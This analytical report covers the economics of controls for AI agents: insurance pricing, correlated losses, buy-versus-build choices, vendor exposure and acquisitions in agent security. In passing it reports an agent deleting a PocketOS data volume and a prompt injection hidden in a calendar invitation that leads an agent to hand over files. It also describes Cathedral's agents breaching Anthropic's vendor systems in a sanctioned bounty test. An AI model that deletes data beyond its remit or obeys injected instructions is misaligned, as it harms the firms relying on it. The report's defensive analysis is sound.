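The method also requires the agent to have a narrow job. The number of comparable traces it needs grows in proportion to the number of features the insurer tracks and, if everything else stays the same, with the fourth power of the largest possible loss. An agent that only processes invoices might produce enough, but one that does whatever its user asks probably won't, and Xu and colleagues don't think their method can price the losses it causes.

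### Why one price drives away safer customers

A simpler policy would charge every user of an agent the same amount, but this invites adverse selection, the tendency of riskier customers to buy cover when insurers can't tell them from safer ones. This can happen quickly under the assumptions in Xu and colleagues' simulation, where four equally common kinds of task have an average expected loss of about $19,900. That average would be the flat price before any margin.

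| Task | Chance of a claim | Average claim | Expected loss | Effect of the flat price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 15% | $501,000 | $75,150 | Underpays by $55,200 |
| Coding | 12% | $24,300 | $2,916 | Overpays by $17,000 |
| Web and customer support | 10% | $13,400 | $1,340 | Overpays by $18,600 |
| Documents | 7% | $4,100 | $287 | Overpays by $19,600 |

A customer would not pay $19,900 to insure a document task with an expected loss of $287. The document, web and coding customers therefore leave, and the price rises to $75,150 for the financial customers who remain.

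These loss estimates are far too high for ordinary work, because the claim probabilities come from how often agents fail benchmark tasks, and most failures don't lead to a claim. An insurer can also learn whether an agent makes payments or summarizes documents by asking the customer, without seeing a trace. Much of the improvement over flat pricing could come from that one question.

Traces and tests are more useful for telling similar customers apart. Suppose four manufacturers use the same invoice agent but have different controls, and their expected losses are $100,000, $200,000, $300,000 and $400,000. Each will pay up to 20% more than its expected loss. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge at least the average, $250,000. The two firms with the best controls would pay at most $120,000 and $240,000, so they go uninsured, although both would have bought insurance at a price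 that reflected their own risk. The insurer then has to charge the other two at least $350,000, their average expected loss, which both will pay.

Companies with similar AI technology can have very different safeguards. Trout and colleagues cite a study that tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' AI models. The results varied widely between models of similar age and ability, apparently because of their safeguards. An insurer that charged all the companies the same premium would attract those with the weakest safeguards.

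### Losses that arrive together

An insurer usually becomes safer as it adds customers, because unrelated losses rarely happen at once. Agents weaken this protection because many of them depend on the same few companies. According to Trout and colleagues, three model developers account for over 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services that agents run on. A bad update at one of these companies could produce thousands of claims.

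Xu and colleagues model this with a shared flaw that strikes all customers in a given year with probability *q*. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

*q(1 − q)(claim with the flaw − claim without it)²*

where each claim is the expected amount per customer. The number of customers doesn't appear, so adding more can't remove this part of the risk.

Suppose customers claim an average of $10,000 in an ordinary year and $50,000 in a year with the flaw, which has a 1% chance. The limit is 0.01 × 0.99 × $40,000², which gives a standard deviation of about $3,980. If each customer's own claims have a standard deviation of $50,000, the insurer's average claim varies as follows.

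| Number of customers | Standard deviation without a shared flaw | Standard deviation with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5,000 | $6,390 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $4,010 |
| 1,000,000 | $50 | $3,980 |

The accumulation factor in the earlier premium formula doesn't fully solve this. With 10,000 customers, a factor of 1.3 brings in an extra $3,000 each, or $30 million a year. That is well above the flaw's average cost of $400 per customer a year, but when the flaw strikes, it adds $400 million of claims at once, more than 13 years of the extra charge. The chance that it strikes within the first 13 years is about 12%. The insurer therefore needs capital or reinsurance from the start, and has to charge customers for that as well.

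Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk is still low or manageable, partly because most agents do narrow jobs and many developers can switch to another company's model. Switching helps when a model goes offline, but it doesn't recover money that an agent has already sent.

Insurers and firms can disagree even about how many losses occurred. Suppose a flawed model update causes an agent to make 500 wrong payments of $10,000 each. The policy has a $5 million limit, and the firm pays the first $25,000 of each loss. The insurer owes $4,975,000 if the 500 payments count as one loss, but nothing if they count as 500 losses, because each is below $25,000. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should state in advance when several errors count as a single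 loss.

They also suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model, at least for now. This exclusion would protect an insurer from the most obvious shared flaw, but it could remove much of the coverage a deployer wants. In the PocketOS case, an insurer could attribute the loss to the model's decision to delete the volume, while PocketOS could attribute it to the token that allowed the deletion. Even with a detailed log of exactly what the agent did, they might still disagree about which failure caused the loss.

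## Why firms buy controls or build them

A firm can buy controls for its agents, build them in-house, or do some of each. Most research on this choice concerns cybersecurity, especially managed security service providers, which run firewalls, monitoring and other defenses for their clients. With agent controls, as with these services, the client can't easily tell how hard the provider is working.

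Firms have to set some controls themselves, because no vendor can choose who at the firm is responsible for the invoice agent or whether the agent needs to see payroll. The choice between buying and building matters most for runtime checks, monitoring and shut-off, which somebody has to write, connect to the firm's systems and maintain.

### What a vendor can do more cheaply

Software costs a lot to write and very little to copy. If a runtime check costs $4 million a year to develop and maintain, a vendor with 100 customers can cover that with $40,000 from each. A check built in-house can be much simpler because it only has to work with one firm's agents, but that firm pays for all of it.

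A vendor can also spread staff costs, because one night shift can watch many clients at once. A firm that watches its own agents around the clock needs more than four people on 40-hour weeks, even if nothing happens on most nights. Ding and Yurcik's *A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding the Information Security outsourcing Market* gives prices from the early 2000s for managing devices such as firewalls. An in-house specialist cost $8,000 to $16,000 a month, and round-the-clock cover could more than triple that, while providers charged $600 to $4,000. An AI monitor might narrow this gap today, because a firm could run one all night without hiring a night shift.

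A vendor also sees incidents at many firms, as an insurer does, and can fix a weakness for all its customers after one of them is hit. Railway did this when it extended its delayed deletion after the PocketOS incident.

Buying is usually faster too. In the earlier example about waiting, the control would save an average of $134,000 a year. If a firm can install a product in two months but needs nine to build its own, the extra seven months cost it about $78,000 on average, and about $233,000 if the firm turns out to be in the dangerous case.

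A bank or an insurer may also not believe a supplier's own report that its payment check works. This gives the supplier a reason to buy an outside test, but not necessarily the control, since it can build its own check and pay somebody else to attack it.

### A break-even example

Suppose a firm has *n* agents that must work with *s* systems it wrote itself, such as an old inventory database no vendor has seen. All prices here are invented and are per year.

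Building costs $400,000 for the engineers who maintain the control, plus $1,000 for each agent and $10,000 for each system. Buying costs $50,000 in staff time to choose and supervise the vendor, plus $6,000 for each agent and $20,000 for each system, because someone has to adapt the vendor's product to it. Both versions protect the firm equally well. Building is cheaper when

*400,000 + 1,000n + 10,000s < 50,000 + 6,000n + 20,000s*

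which simplifies to

*n + 2s > 70*

| Agents | In-house systems | Cost of building | Cost of buying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | $461,000 | $216,000 | Buy |
| 40 | 15 | $590,000 | $590,000 | Equal |
| 100 | 5 | $550,000 | $750,000 | Build |
| 30 | 30 | $730,000 | $830,000 | Build |

The first row has 11 agents because organizations in IDC's survey averaged about 11 agent-enabled workflows. At these prices, a firm with 11 agents would need 30 unusual systems before building made sense.

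The break-even point can move a long way. If coding agents halve the $400,000 that engineers cost, the firm should build once *n* + 2*s* passes 30. But a vendor that halves its price per agent for large customers would win back the firm with 100 agents, whose cost of buying would fall to $450,000. Large firms have the best case for building, but they also have the most bargaining power, so size alone doesn't determine whether they should build.

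### Renting instead of waiting

In the waiting example, a firm could spend $600,000 on a control that would save either $400,000 or $20,000 a year. Buying at once was worth $874,000, while waiting a year to learn how much the control would save was worth $1,036,000. Suppose a vendor offers the same control for $54,500 a year, and the firm can cancel at the end of any year. If the firm kept the control forever, the fees would be worth almost exactly $600,000 today.

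In the first year, the firm expects to save $134,000 and pays $54,500. It then cancels if the annual savings turn out to be $20,000, and renews if they are $400,000. Subscribing now is therefore worth

*($134,000 − $54,500) + 0.3 × 11 × ($400,000 − $54,500)/1.1 ≈ $1,116,000*

This is about $80,000 more than waiting. The firm can change its mind after subscribing, so waiting no longer saves it from a $380,000 mistake. The most it can lose by subscribing too early is $34,500, the first year's fee minus the $20,000 saved.

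A firm that would rather build its own control can rent one first. If the fee for a year is below $134,000, the firm does better to rent for that year, and then spend $600,000 on the rebuild if the savings are high, than to go the year without the control. Subscriptions can therefore lead firms to adopt controls earlier, even if they don't want to depend on a vendor for long.

The advantage shrinks if the subscription is harder to cancel than it looks. A three-year minimum contract would cut the advantage from about $80,000 to $38,000, because the firm would have to keep paying even after learning that the control wasn't worth the money. The firm also can't recover the cost of connecting the product, and if that cost exceeds about $109,000, waiting is the better choice again.

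The example also assumes that the firm learns as much with the control running as without it. That is reasonable if the product records every payment it stops, since the firm can then work out what those payments would have cost. A product that blocks payments without recording them would leave the firm unsure whether to renew.

### Lock-in

The economist Oliver Williamson explained why firms do some work themselves that they could buy from others. A buyer may have many suppliers to choose from before it signs a contract. Once it has made investments that are useful only with one supplier, it loses much of its bargaining power, and the supplier can raise the price or provide worse service.

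Agent controls often require investments of this kind. The firm writes its rules in the vendor's format, connects the product to each payment route and trains its staff to read the alerts. If switching to a rival would cost $200,000, the vendor in the subscription example could raise its fee by about $18,000 a year, or a third, before leaving became worthwhile.

Ding and Yurcik cite a study of American and British organizations that outsourced their IT. The study recommends short contracts, detailed fees, outsourcing only selected work, and inviting bids from both the firm's own staff and outsiders. Short contracts help less when switching is expensive, because each renewal gives the vendor another chance to raise the price. A cap on renewal prices and a right to export the rules and logs in a usable format would probably help more.

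Transaction costs, the expense of finding a supplier and negotiating and enforcing a contract, may matter less in practice than the theory implies. Ding and Yurcik also cite a study of American banks in which suppliers' lower production costs strongly influenced decisions to outsource IT, while transaction costs had a much smaller effect. But those banks already knew how to buy IT, and few firms have much experience of buying agent controls.

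Building creates a dependence too. A firm whose payment check was written by two engineers has a problem if both of them leave.

### A vendor that bears little of the loss

Many software contracts cap the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees. Under such a cap, the vendor in the subscription example would owe at most $54,500 for a $4 million incident, or 1.4% of the loss. In the earlier calculations, even a firm that bore 10% of a loss spent nothing to prevent it.

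Concern for its reputation should make the vendor more careful than the capped damages alone would. With 100 customers it earns $5.45 million a year, so a failure that drove away one customer in ten would cost it $545,000 a year, ten times the capped damages. But reputation has this effect only if the other customers hear about the failure and blame the vendor for it. Ding and Yurcik point out that in cybersecurity, a well-defended system can fail under heavy attack and a neglected one can run for a long time without trouble.

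The proposed solution is to tie the vendor's pay to its results in each period. A fixed fee is best only when the client can observe the vendor's effort. For controls on AI agents, test results may be a better basis for payment than incidents, since a client can run thousands of forged invoices through a check but may see a real forgery only once a year.

A firm also needs someone to detect when its controls fail. *Outsourcing Information Security* analyzes the common practice of hiring one provider both to prevent breaches and to detect them, and finds that it gives the provider much less incentive to detect them, presumably because each breach it finds is evidence that it failed to prevent one. Using two providers solves that problem, but the result can be worse than with one, because prevention and detection work better together and the two providers' interests may not match the client's.

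A provider may also have reason to misstate the danger. *Information security as a credence good* (Ke, Hui and Yue, 2013) compares security with other services in which the seller diagnoses the problem and then sells the fix. A car owner who can't judge whether the brakes need replacing has to trust the mechanic. Likewise, a firm that asks a vendor how risky its agents are should expect the vendor to recommend its own products.

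Clients can also fail to act on their vendors' warnings. The retailer Target had outsourced its security monitoring to FireEye. FireEye warned Target of the 2013 breach, but Target didn't act on the warning, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2021). The breach cost Target $148 million.

Economists call it double moral hazard when a client and a vendor can each slack off without the other noticing. The usual remedy in security contracts is a refund after a breach, but *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* shows that refunds can't solve the problem. Roughly, a bigger refund gives the vendor more reason to take care and the client less. The paper proposes a contract that covers several of the vendor's clients at once and sets the payments among them for each combination of breaches. In theory, this leads everyone to take the right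 amount of care, but rival firms, such as two banks, seem unlikely to sign such a contract.

*Bilateral liability-based contracts in information security outsourcing* (Hui, Ke and colleagues, 2019) suggests a simpler arrangement, borrowed from negligence law, in which liability depends on how much care each side took. This can work as well as the ideal contract, but only if someone can verify after a breach what each side did. Agents may suit this arrangement well, because a complete trace would show whether the firm had sent a payment through the vendor's check and whether the check had flagged it. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on who keeps the trace, since the vendor might otherwise hold the only evidence against itself.

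All of this research is theoretical and deals with cybersecurity. *Sourcing Information Security Operations* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2017) finds that when firms compete and their risks are linked, a firm may keep security in-house even if a vendor would do it better, or outsource it even if the vendor would do it no better. Suppose two rival booking-software companies would each gain customers if the other had an incident. Neither would gain if both had incidents on the same day. If sharing a vendor makes that more likely, each has a reason to avoid the vendor its rival uses, even if that vendor is the best one. If an incident at one company would instead scare customers away from both, each has a reason to use the same vendor as its rival.

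Legal requirements can push many firms toward the same vendor. *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement* (Hui, Hui and Yue, 2012) finds that a mandatory security standard makes a provider work harder but also leads it to take on more clients. Each client may be better protected, but one failure at the provider can affect more clients.

### When the vendor is the way in

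A product that monitors an agent usually needs access to whatever the agent reads, and a product that can stop the agent needs some authority over the firm's systems. An intruder who breaks into the vendor may gain both that access and that authority.

A test at Anthropic in October 2026 showed how purchased software can give attackers a way in, although this software was for ordinary business tasks, not for controlling agents. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), used AI agents to look for weaknesses under an Anthropic program that rewards outsiders for finding them. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Cathedral first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. It then turned to business software from other companies.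 Cathedral says its agents needed less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

Anthropic confirmed Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing all of its activity, while Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Cathedral gains from alarm because it sells cybersecurity, and Anthropic has the opposite interest, but they agree on how Cathedral got in.

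Anthropic's own monitoring limited the damage. It flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day, according to a statement quoted in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Anthropic also disabled the affected products until their vendors confirmed a fix, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (*AI Startup Founded by Former DOGE Members Says It Breached Anthropic's Internal Systems Within 12 Hours*, 2026). A company can usually manage without its sales software for a few days, but if it disables the product that checks its payment agent, it has to either stop the agent or let it run unchecked.

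Ifeng also cites Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding company Cognition, who reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Washington Post*. Stamos said outside applications connected to a company's systems are a problem for everyone, but he thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

OpenAI had a similar problem in November 2025, when an intruder broke into Mixpanel, a company that analyzed how people used OpenAI's website. *Fortress and Gatekeeper* (Chen and Anwar, 2026) reconstructs the case from public statements. Mixpanel detected an attack by text message on 8 November and learned the next day that the intruder had exported customer data. OpenAI received the affected dataset on 25 November. The dataset may have included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but it did not contain chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI notified the affected users, stopped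 using Mixpanel and raised its security requirements for other vendors.

Chen and Anwar call this relationship "transitive trust". OpenAI's users trusted OpenAI, which trusted Mixpanel, and most of those users had probably never heard of Mixpanel. A firm has to answer to its customers for the vendor it chose, but it can't see much of what the vendor does.

The break-even calculation should include the added exposure. If using a vendor adds a 1% annual chance of a $5 million loss, buying costs an average of $50,000 more a year, and building becomes cheaper once *n* + 2*s* passes 60 instead of 70. This change is modest, but it would be much larger for a product that can read every customer record and close to zero for one that receives only the amount and destination of each payment.

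Building doesn't remove the problem, because firms that build rarely write everything themselves. They can start from free open-source software, such as Open Policy Agent, which checks requests against written rules, or NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for restricting applications built on language models. They then depend on whoever maintains it. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces a leak at Anthropic to a breach at Mercor, which handles data for model companies, and from there to one at LiteLLM. LiteLLM makes an open-source gateway that firms use to route and log their calls to AI models. The LiteLLM breach allegedly stemmed from fake security credentials from one of its suppliers, Delve.

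### What firms choose

Surveys of software in general are mixed on whether firms build or buy. In Futurum Group's *Enterprises Maintain 56% Build-In-House Preference Despite SaaS Strengths* (2026), 56% of 830 IT decision-makers preferred to build most applications in-house and buy only where necessary, almost the same share as six months earlier. However, this figure measures preferences rather than actual purchases. In a 2025 survey on data management reported in WatersTechnology's *Vendors are winning the AI buy-vs-build debate*, 80% of participants said that in-house tools made up less than half of their firms' technology for language models.

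Forkast reports that McKinsey found nearly half of the companies it classes as high performers were skipping some software purchases, compared with 31% of their peers. Lieven Van der Veken, a McKinsey partner, links the trend to coding agents. This fits the break-even example, where cheaper engineering favors building. The finding doesn't show that building made these companies successful, since they may have better engineers. McKinsey also sells advice to companies making this choice.

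In cybersecurity, most firms both buy and build. Nearly all security executives outsource at least some of the work, according to TechTarget's *Cybersecurity outsourcing*. BCG's survey of security chiefs found 19% using in-house models, but that figure covers AI tools that help the security team, not controls on agents. The ransomware victims described earlier moved toward established vendors after the attacks.

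Vendors supply most of the advice on AI governance tools. *The Build vs. Buy Math* (Sanders, 2026), written for Credo AI, which sells ready-made tools, warns that a custom tool is "a permanent software commitment" and not a one-time project. The warning is fair, and the break-even example accounts for it by including the engineers' cost every year. But a firm that buys a subscription must also keep paying for as long as it needs the control.

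*Buy Vs. Build* (Evans, 2026) is more informative because it partly goes against its author's interest. Evans is a marketing director at OneTrust, another seller of governance software, and concedes that many organizations have built their own tools over the past year, particularly for intake and triage. Employees propose new uses of AI through intake, and triage sorts the proposals by risk. Both work differently at every firm, and a firm can build them with a form and a spreadsheet, but neither restricts what an agent does. Roval AI's *Buyers guide agent governance platforms*, also from an interested party, describes engineers building their own registries of agents and prices established compliance software at $100,000 to $500,000 or more a year.

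A firm that buys one tool may still need others. Gartner forecasts that large enterprises will use an average of ten products for governance, risk and compliance by 2028, up from eight in 2025. It argues that the older products can't handle AI, so firms also need a specialized platform. Each extra product adds another vendor to supervise.

The AI developers' choices are easier to explain than these averages. OpenAI built its own system for halting training jobs because the system had to work closely with computers and software that no outside vendor would know, so *s* in the break-even example was very large. Anthropic, by contrast, had hired Irregular to run its test environment. An in-house team could also have left the internet connection open, but not because of a misunderstanding between a client and its contractor.

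A small company like PocketOS was unlikely to build a runtime check or hire anyone to watch its coding agent at night. The control it most needed was the undo feature, which only Railway could build because Railway held the data. For a small deployer, the choice of host can matter more than whether to buy or build controls.

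## Who sells agent controls, and can independent vendors survive?

A firm that buys its controls can choose from hundreds of sellers. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* lists 466 companies that sell security for AI agents. Prompt Security now belongs to a larger security company, SentinelOne, and many of the others may also be acquired.

An independent vendor is a company whose main product is controls for agents that other companies make or host. A platform vendor is a large cloud, software, security or model company that sells agent controls along with other products. A platform vendor can afford to give away controls that an independent has to charge for. An independent may also be acquired within a year, leaving its customers to deal with the new owner.

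### What firms can buy

Most products do one or more of five jobs.

| Product | What it would do for the invoice agent | Some sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Governance records | List the agent, its owner and its risks, and keep evidence for auditors | Credo AI, OneTrust |
| Agent identity | Give the agent its own account, limit its access and revoke it | Microsoft, Okta, SailPoint, Saviynt |
| Runtime checks | Examine each payment request and stop suspicious ones | F5, Palo Alto Networks, Zenity |
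| Monitoring | Record what the agent does and flag unusual behavior | Fiddler, Microsoft |
| Testing | Attack the agent with forged invoices before it goes live | Dreadnode, Promptfoo, Virtue AI |

Prompt Security puts 304 companies under observability and governance and 237 under runtime protection, so at least 75 of the 466 must appear in both categories.

Zenity, for example, sells software that maps the agents on a firm's network and flags permissions that are too broad, such as an agent's ability to change a database it only needs to read. An administrator describes forbidden behavior in ordinary language, and an AI assistant turns the description into rules. The software then checks every action against the rules and blocks violations or shuts down the agent (Deutscher, 2026, *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*).

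Fiddler and Dreadnode do more of their work before an agent goes live. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Fiddler tries different models and settings to find the least risky combination, and Dreadnode attacks the agent with more than 100 known methods. Fiddler also filters the agent's traffic once it is live, and says this adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request. Over the invoice agent's 10,000 payments, that would add about 13 minutes a year. Human approval of the same payments cost $30,000 in the earlier example.

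The products on sale are a poor match for what went wrong in the best-known incidents. *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market* (Zeltser, 2026) draws on a catalog of AI security products that Zeltser built with Sounil Yu. More than a hundred of the products protect or monitor prompts, agent memory and other data while an AI system runs, but fewer than a dozen help a firm respond to an incident or recover from it. One of these, Rubrik Agent Cloud, can reverse an agent's actions, which is the kind of help PocketOS needed. Such products may be scarce because an outside vendor, unlike a host such as Railway, would need its own copy of the data. Zeltser advises firms to treat recovery as a job for their staff and the backup tools they already own.

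### What Microsoft charges

Microsoft has made Agent 365 generally available. The product gives each agent its own identity and lets administrators watch and manage agents alongside their firm's other Microsoft accounts. Licensing School's *Agent 365 GA announcement* (2026) gives the price as $15 per user a month from 1 May 2026.

During the preview, firms assigned licenses to agents. Now the license belongs to a person and covers every agent that acts for that person. Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026) adds that the license sets no fixed limit on how many agents one person can oversee.

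The bill therefore depends more on the number of people than on the number of agents. A firm with five licensed people overseeing 11 agents pays $900 a year. A firm with 1,000 employees who each have an assistant acting for them pays $180,000, even if the assistants only summarize email. The hypothetical vendor in the last section, at $6,000 an agent, would charge $66,000 for the first firm's 11 agents. Its product might do much more, but its sales staff would have to justify the higher price.

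### Why the market-size estimates disagree

Gartner expects firms to spend $492 million on AI governance platforms in 2026 and over $1 billion in 2030. That is growth of about 19% a year, which is modest for a new market. By contrast, enterprises surveyed for IDC's *Agent Governance Has Now Become a Core AI Investment* (2026) allocated an average of 16.7% of their planned AI spending to AI and agent security and governance.

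A rough calculation shows how far apart these figures are. In IDC's other survey, enterprises that could see their agent costs spent an average of about $1.4 million a year running agents. If that were a firm's whole AI budget, 16.7% of it would be about $236,000. About 2,100 such firms would together spend Gartner's $492 million, yet IDC thinks nearly every enterprise in the world uses agents.

Most of the gap probably comes from definitions. Gartner's total includes only governance platforms. IDC's category is broad enough to include identity software, security tests, consultants and the salaries of people who review agents' work. IDC's percentage could also include the wages of engineers who build a payment check for their own firm.

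The survey method may add to the gap. IDC asked about planned spending, which firms can cut later. Its 16.7% is also almost exactly one sixth, the share respondents would report if they split their budgets evenly among six categories. IDC says the share is on a par with other core layers of AI technology, which fits this explanation, but it doesn't list the categories, so the match may be a coincidence.

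The average percentage that firms allot can also be much higher than the share of their combined budgets. If nine firms with AI budgets of $100,000 each allot 18% to security and governance, and one firm with a budget of $10 million allots 5%, the average is 16.7%, but only 6% of the total money is allotted to them.

Estimates of investment in the vendors differ even more. Momentum Cyber's *The Capital Markets of AI in Cybersecurity* (2026) counts more than $15 billion invested in AI security since 2022. Zeltser cites an analysis by Mike Privette in which AI security received 3% of all money invested in cybersecurity companies over three years. The two are probably counting different companies, because $15 billion is 3% of $500 billion, an implausibly large total for investment in cybersecurity.

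None of these figures measures the market for agent controls. Gartner's comes closest to counting real purchases, but it covers AI systems that aren't agents and probably leaves out most identity and testing products.

### Who bought the independents

Security companies did most of the buying in 2025 and 2026. These are the main deals with a known or reported price.

| Date | Buyer | Company bought | What it mainly sold | Price |
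|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Model security, testing and runtime checks | $650–700 million |
| 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Monitoring of generative AI use | About $250 million |
| 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Testing and runtime checks | $180 million |
| 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | Finding weaknesses in AI systems | About $105 million |
| Early 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Koi | Control of agents and plugins on employees' computers | $400 million |
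| June 2026 | SailPoint | Entro | Security for agents' accounts and credentials | $200 million |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler | Monitoring and runtime checks | $400 million |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Testing | $95 million |
| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | Permission and runtime checks | About $700 million |

Some of these prices are more certain than others. F5 announced the CalypsoAI price itself. The Protect AI figure is an earlier estimate that SecurityWeek repeated in *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire AI Security Firm Protect AI*. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* gives approximate prices for Prompt Security and Apex. The Koi price comes from CTech's *We identified this new threat vector early*, and the Entro price comes from a press report relayed in *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M* (Deutscher, 2026).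 CrowdStrike didn't disclose what it paid, so *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) relies on the *Wall Street Journal*.

Reports also differ on the price of Zenity. Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) puts it at $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock. EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026) gives a lower figure, but says that F5 is offering extra shares to keep Zenity's employees and that the $700 million is a "cash-free, debt-free" price, which normally means that the buyer pays extra for any cash the company holds. These additions could explain the difference. Zenity had raised money as recently as August, at a valuation of $500 million.

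Other buyers gave no price. Check Point bought Lakera, which sells runtime checks, in 2025, and OpenAI announced in 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes an open-source testing tool. Neither announced the terms at the time. F5 bought SurePath AI in June, between its two larger purchases (F5, 2026). In August, Fortinet agreed to buy Virtue AI (Kerravala, 2026, *Fortinet’s Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*), and the software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*). Buyers also acquired identity companies. Jonathan Care of the research firm KuppingerCole points to Cisco's purchase of Astrix, 1Password's of Apono and Check Point's of Cyata (interviewed in Zorz, 2026, *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*).

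In March 2026, Momentum Cyber, which advises on such deals, still described acquisitions as limited. Since then, the purchases in the table alone have totaled about $1.4 billion.

The acquisitions are weaker evidence of demand from deployers than they seem. Forrester says the acquirers wanted talented staff and a faster route to market, but above all feared being the only major security company without an AI product. An acquirer with that fear might pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a company with few customers.

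### Why a platform may win

A platform vendor can often do more to stop an agent than an independent vendor can. Suppose an agent that pays invoices runs inside another company's accounting software. An independent vendor can block a payment only if the software lets outsiders hold payments for review. If the software only provides a log afterwards, the independent vendor can report a theft but can't prevent it.

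F5 says it is buying Zenity partly to combine the two companies' products. F5's products sit on the network path between agents and the applications they use, so they can block a request, but network traffic alone doesn't show whether the request makes sense. In F5's example, an attacker hides an instruction in a calendar invitation, and the agent reads it and hands over files it has permission to open. Zenity's software has more information about what the agent is supposed to be doing, but its power to intervene depends on each platform. Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, writes that "Zenity alone can enforce to the extent of its integrations" (Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*). F5 wants the combined product to let the agent read the invitation but block the hidden instruction.

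CrowdStrike already runs software on its customers' computers. Its new AI Kill Switch lets an administrator shut down an agent on those computers, cut off its network access and stop it from restarting. CrowdStrike calls this a first step toward coordinating shutdown across cloud systems, browsers and other places where agents work, so the switch may not reach every agent yet.

Platforms also have more data to learn from. F5 plans to use records of the traffic it handles to improve Zenity's models of normal behavior. The investment firm Activant Capital argues in *The Agent Control Plane* (2025) that firms tend to run agents where their data and daily work already are, which favors companies such as Microsoft, Salesforce and Snowflake. Activant invests in start-ups, so it has little reason to exaggerate how hard it is to compete with these companies.

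### Why an independent may survive

Many firms use agents from several makers. Dunlap's *Lack of AI Agent Oversight Brings Dueling Approaches* describes companies struggling to manage hundreds or thousands of agents, built by different teams on different platforms. Such a company might prefer one product that covers all of them. A firm with 11 agents has less reason to, since several of them may come from one supplier.

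Platforms can cover other companies' agents too. Agent 365 supported agents from Amazon Bedrock and Google from the first day, according to Doolpa's *Microsoft Agent 365 Hits General Availability* (2026). Independent vendors would benefit if Microsoft put less effort into its rivals' agents than into its own, but customers would have to test whether it does.

Independence matters most in testing. Suppose a model company uses its own testing tool and finds that its agent pays one forged invoice in 50, while a competitor's pays one in 200. The company has good reason to fix the problem, but also good reason not to publish the comparison. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo creates this kind of conflict. An independent tester has no agent to protect, though it may exaggerate the danger to sell more tests.

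Most of the buyers in the table have a milder conflict of interest. F5 and CrowdStrike mainly protect software that other companies make, so Zenity will probably be more neutral under F5 than it would have been under a model company. Customers can therefore keep some of the benefit of an independent vendor after another company buys it.

Care expects the market to split by product. The products expected to last decide at runtime what an agent may do, taking account of the person it is acting for. Care compares them to the systems that approve or refuse card payments, which grew out of separate fraud-detection tools. Care expects model scanning and most tools that check an AI system's settings to become features of larger products, and describes software that only detects hidden instructions as "on borrowed time". This seems plausible, but the runtime products are also the ones that most need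 a platform's power to block an action, and Zenity, which sold one, chose to join F5.

### How a bundle beats a better product

Suppose a platform vendor sells office software for $90 per user a month and agent controls for another $15. An independent vendor sells controls for $12. A firm with 1,000 users thinks the independent's controls are worth $4 more per user than the platform's, because they work better with agents from other makers. The platform vendor then offers its office software and controls together at a discount.

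| Platform's offer | Extra cost of the platform's controls | Extra cost of the independent's controls | Better deal for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate products | $15 | $12 | Independent, by $7 |
| Bundle for $99 | $9 | $12 | Independent, by $1 |
| Bundle for $95 | $5 | $12 | Platform, by $3 |
| Bundle for $95, office software alone now $95 | $0 | $12 | Platform, by $8 |

To win the customer back from the $95 bundle, the independent has to cut its price from $12 to less than $9, even though its product is no worse than before. In the last row, it has to charge less than $4. The platform vendor can afford the discount because another copy of its software costs it almost nothing and it still earns money on the office software.

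The firm may be better off for now, since the $95 bundle gains it $3 per user a month over its best earlier choice, or $36,000 a year. Raising the price of the office software alone to $95 costs the firm nothing while it buys the bundle, but makes leaving much more expensive. The vendor can also raise the bundle's price later. Given the switching cost from the last section, it could add about $1.50 per user a month before the firm left.

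Microsoft sells such a bundle, Microsoft 365 E7, which includes Agent 365, unlike the cheaper E3 and E5 plans. E7 costs $99 per user a month, according to Doolpa. It contains much more than agent controls, so their real price depends on what else the customer would have bought, and a firm that wants the rest of E7 anyway gets them free. Zeltser advises buyers to check whether they already own a capability before looking for a new product, because another department may have licensed it.

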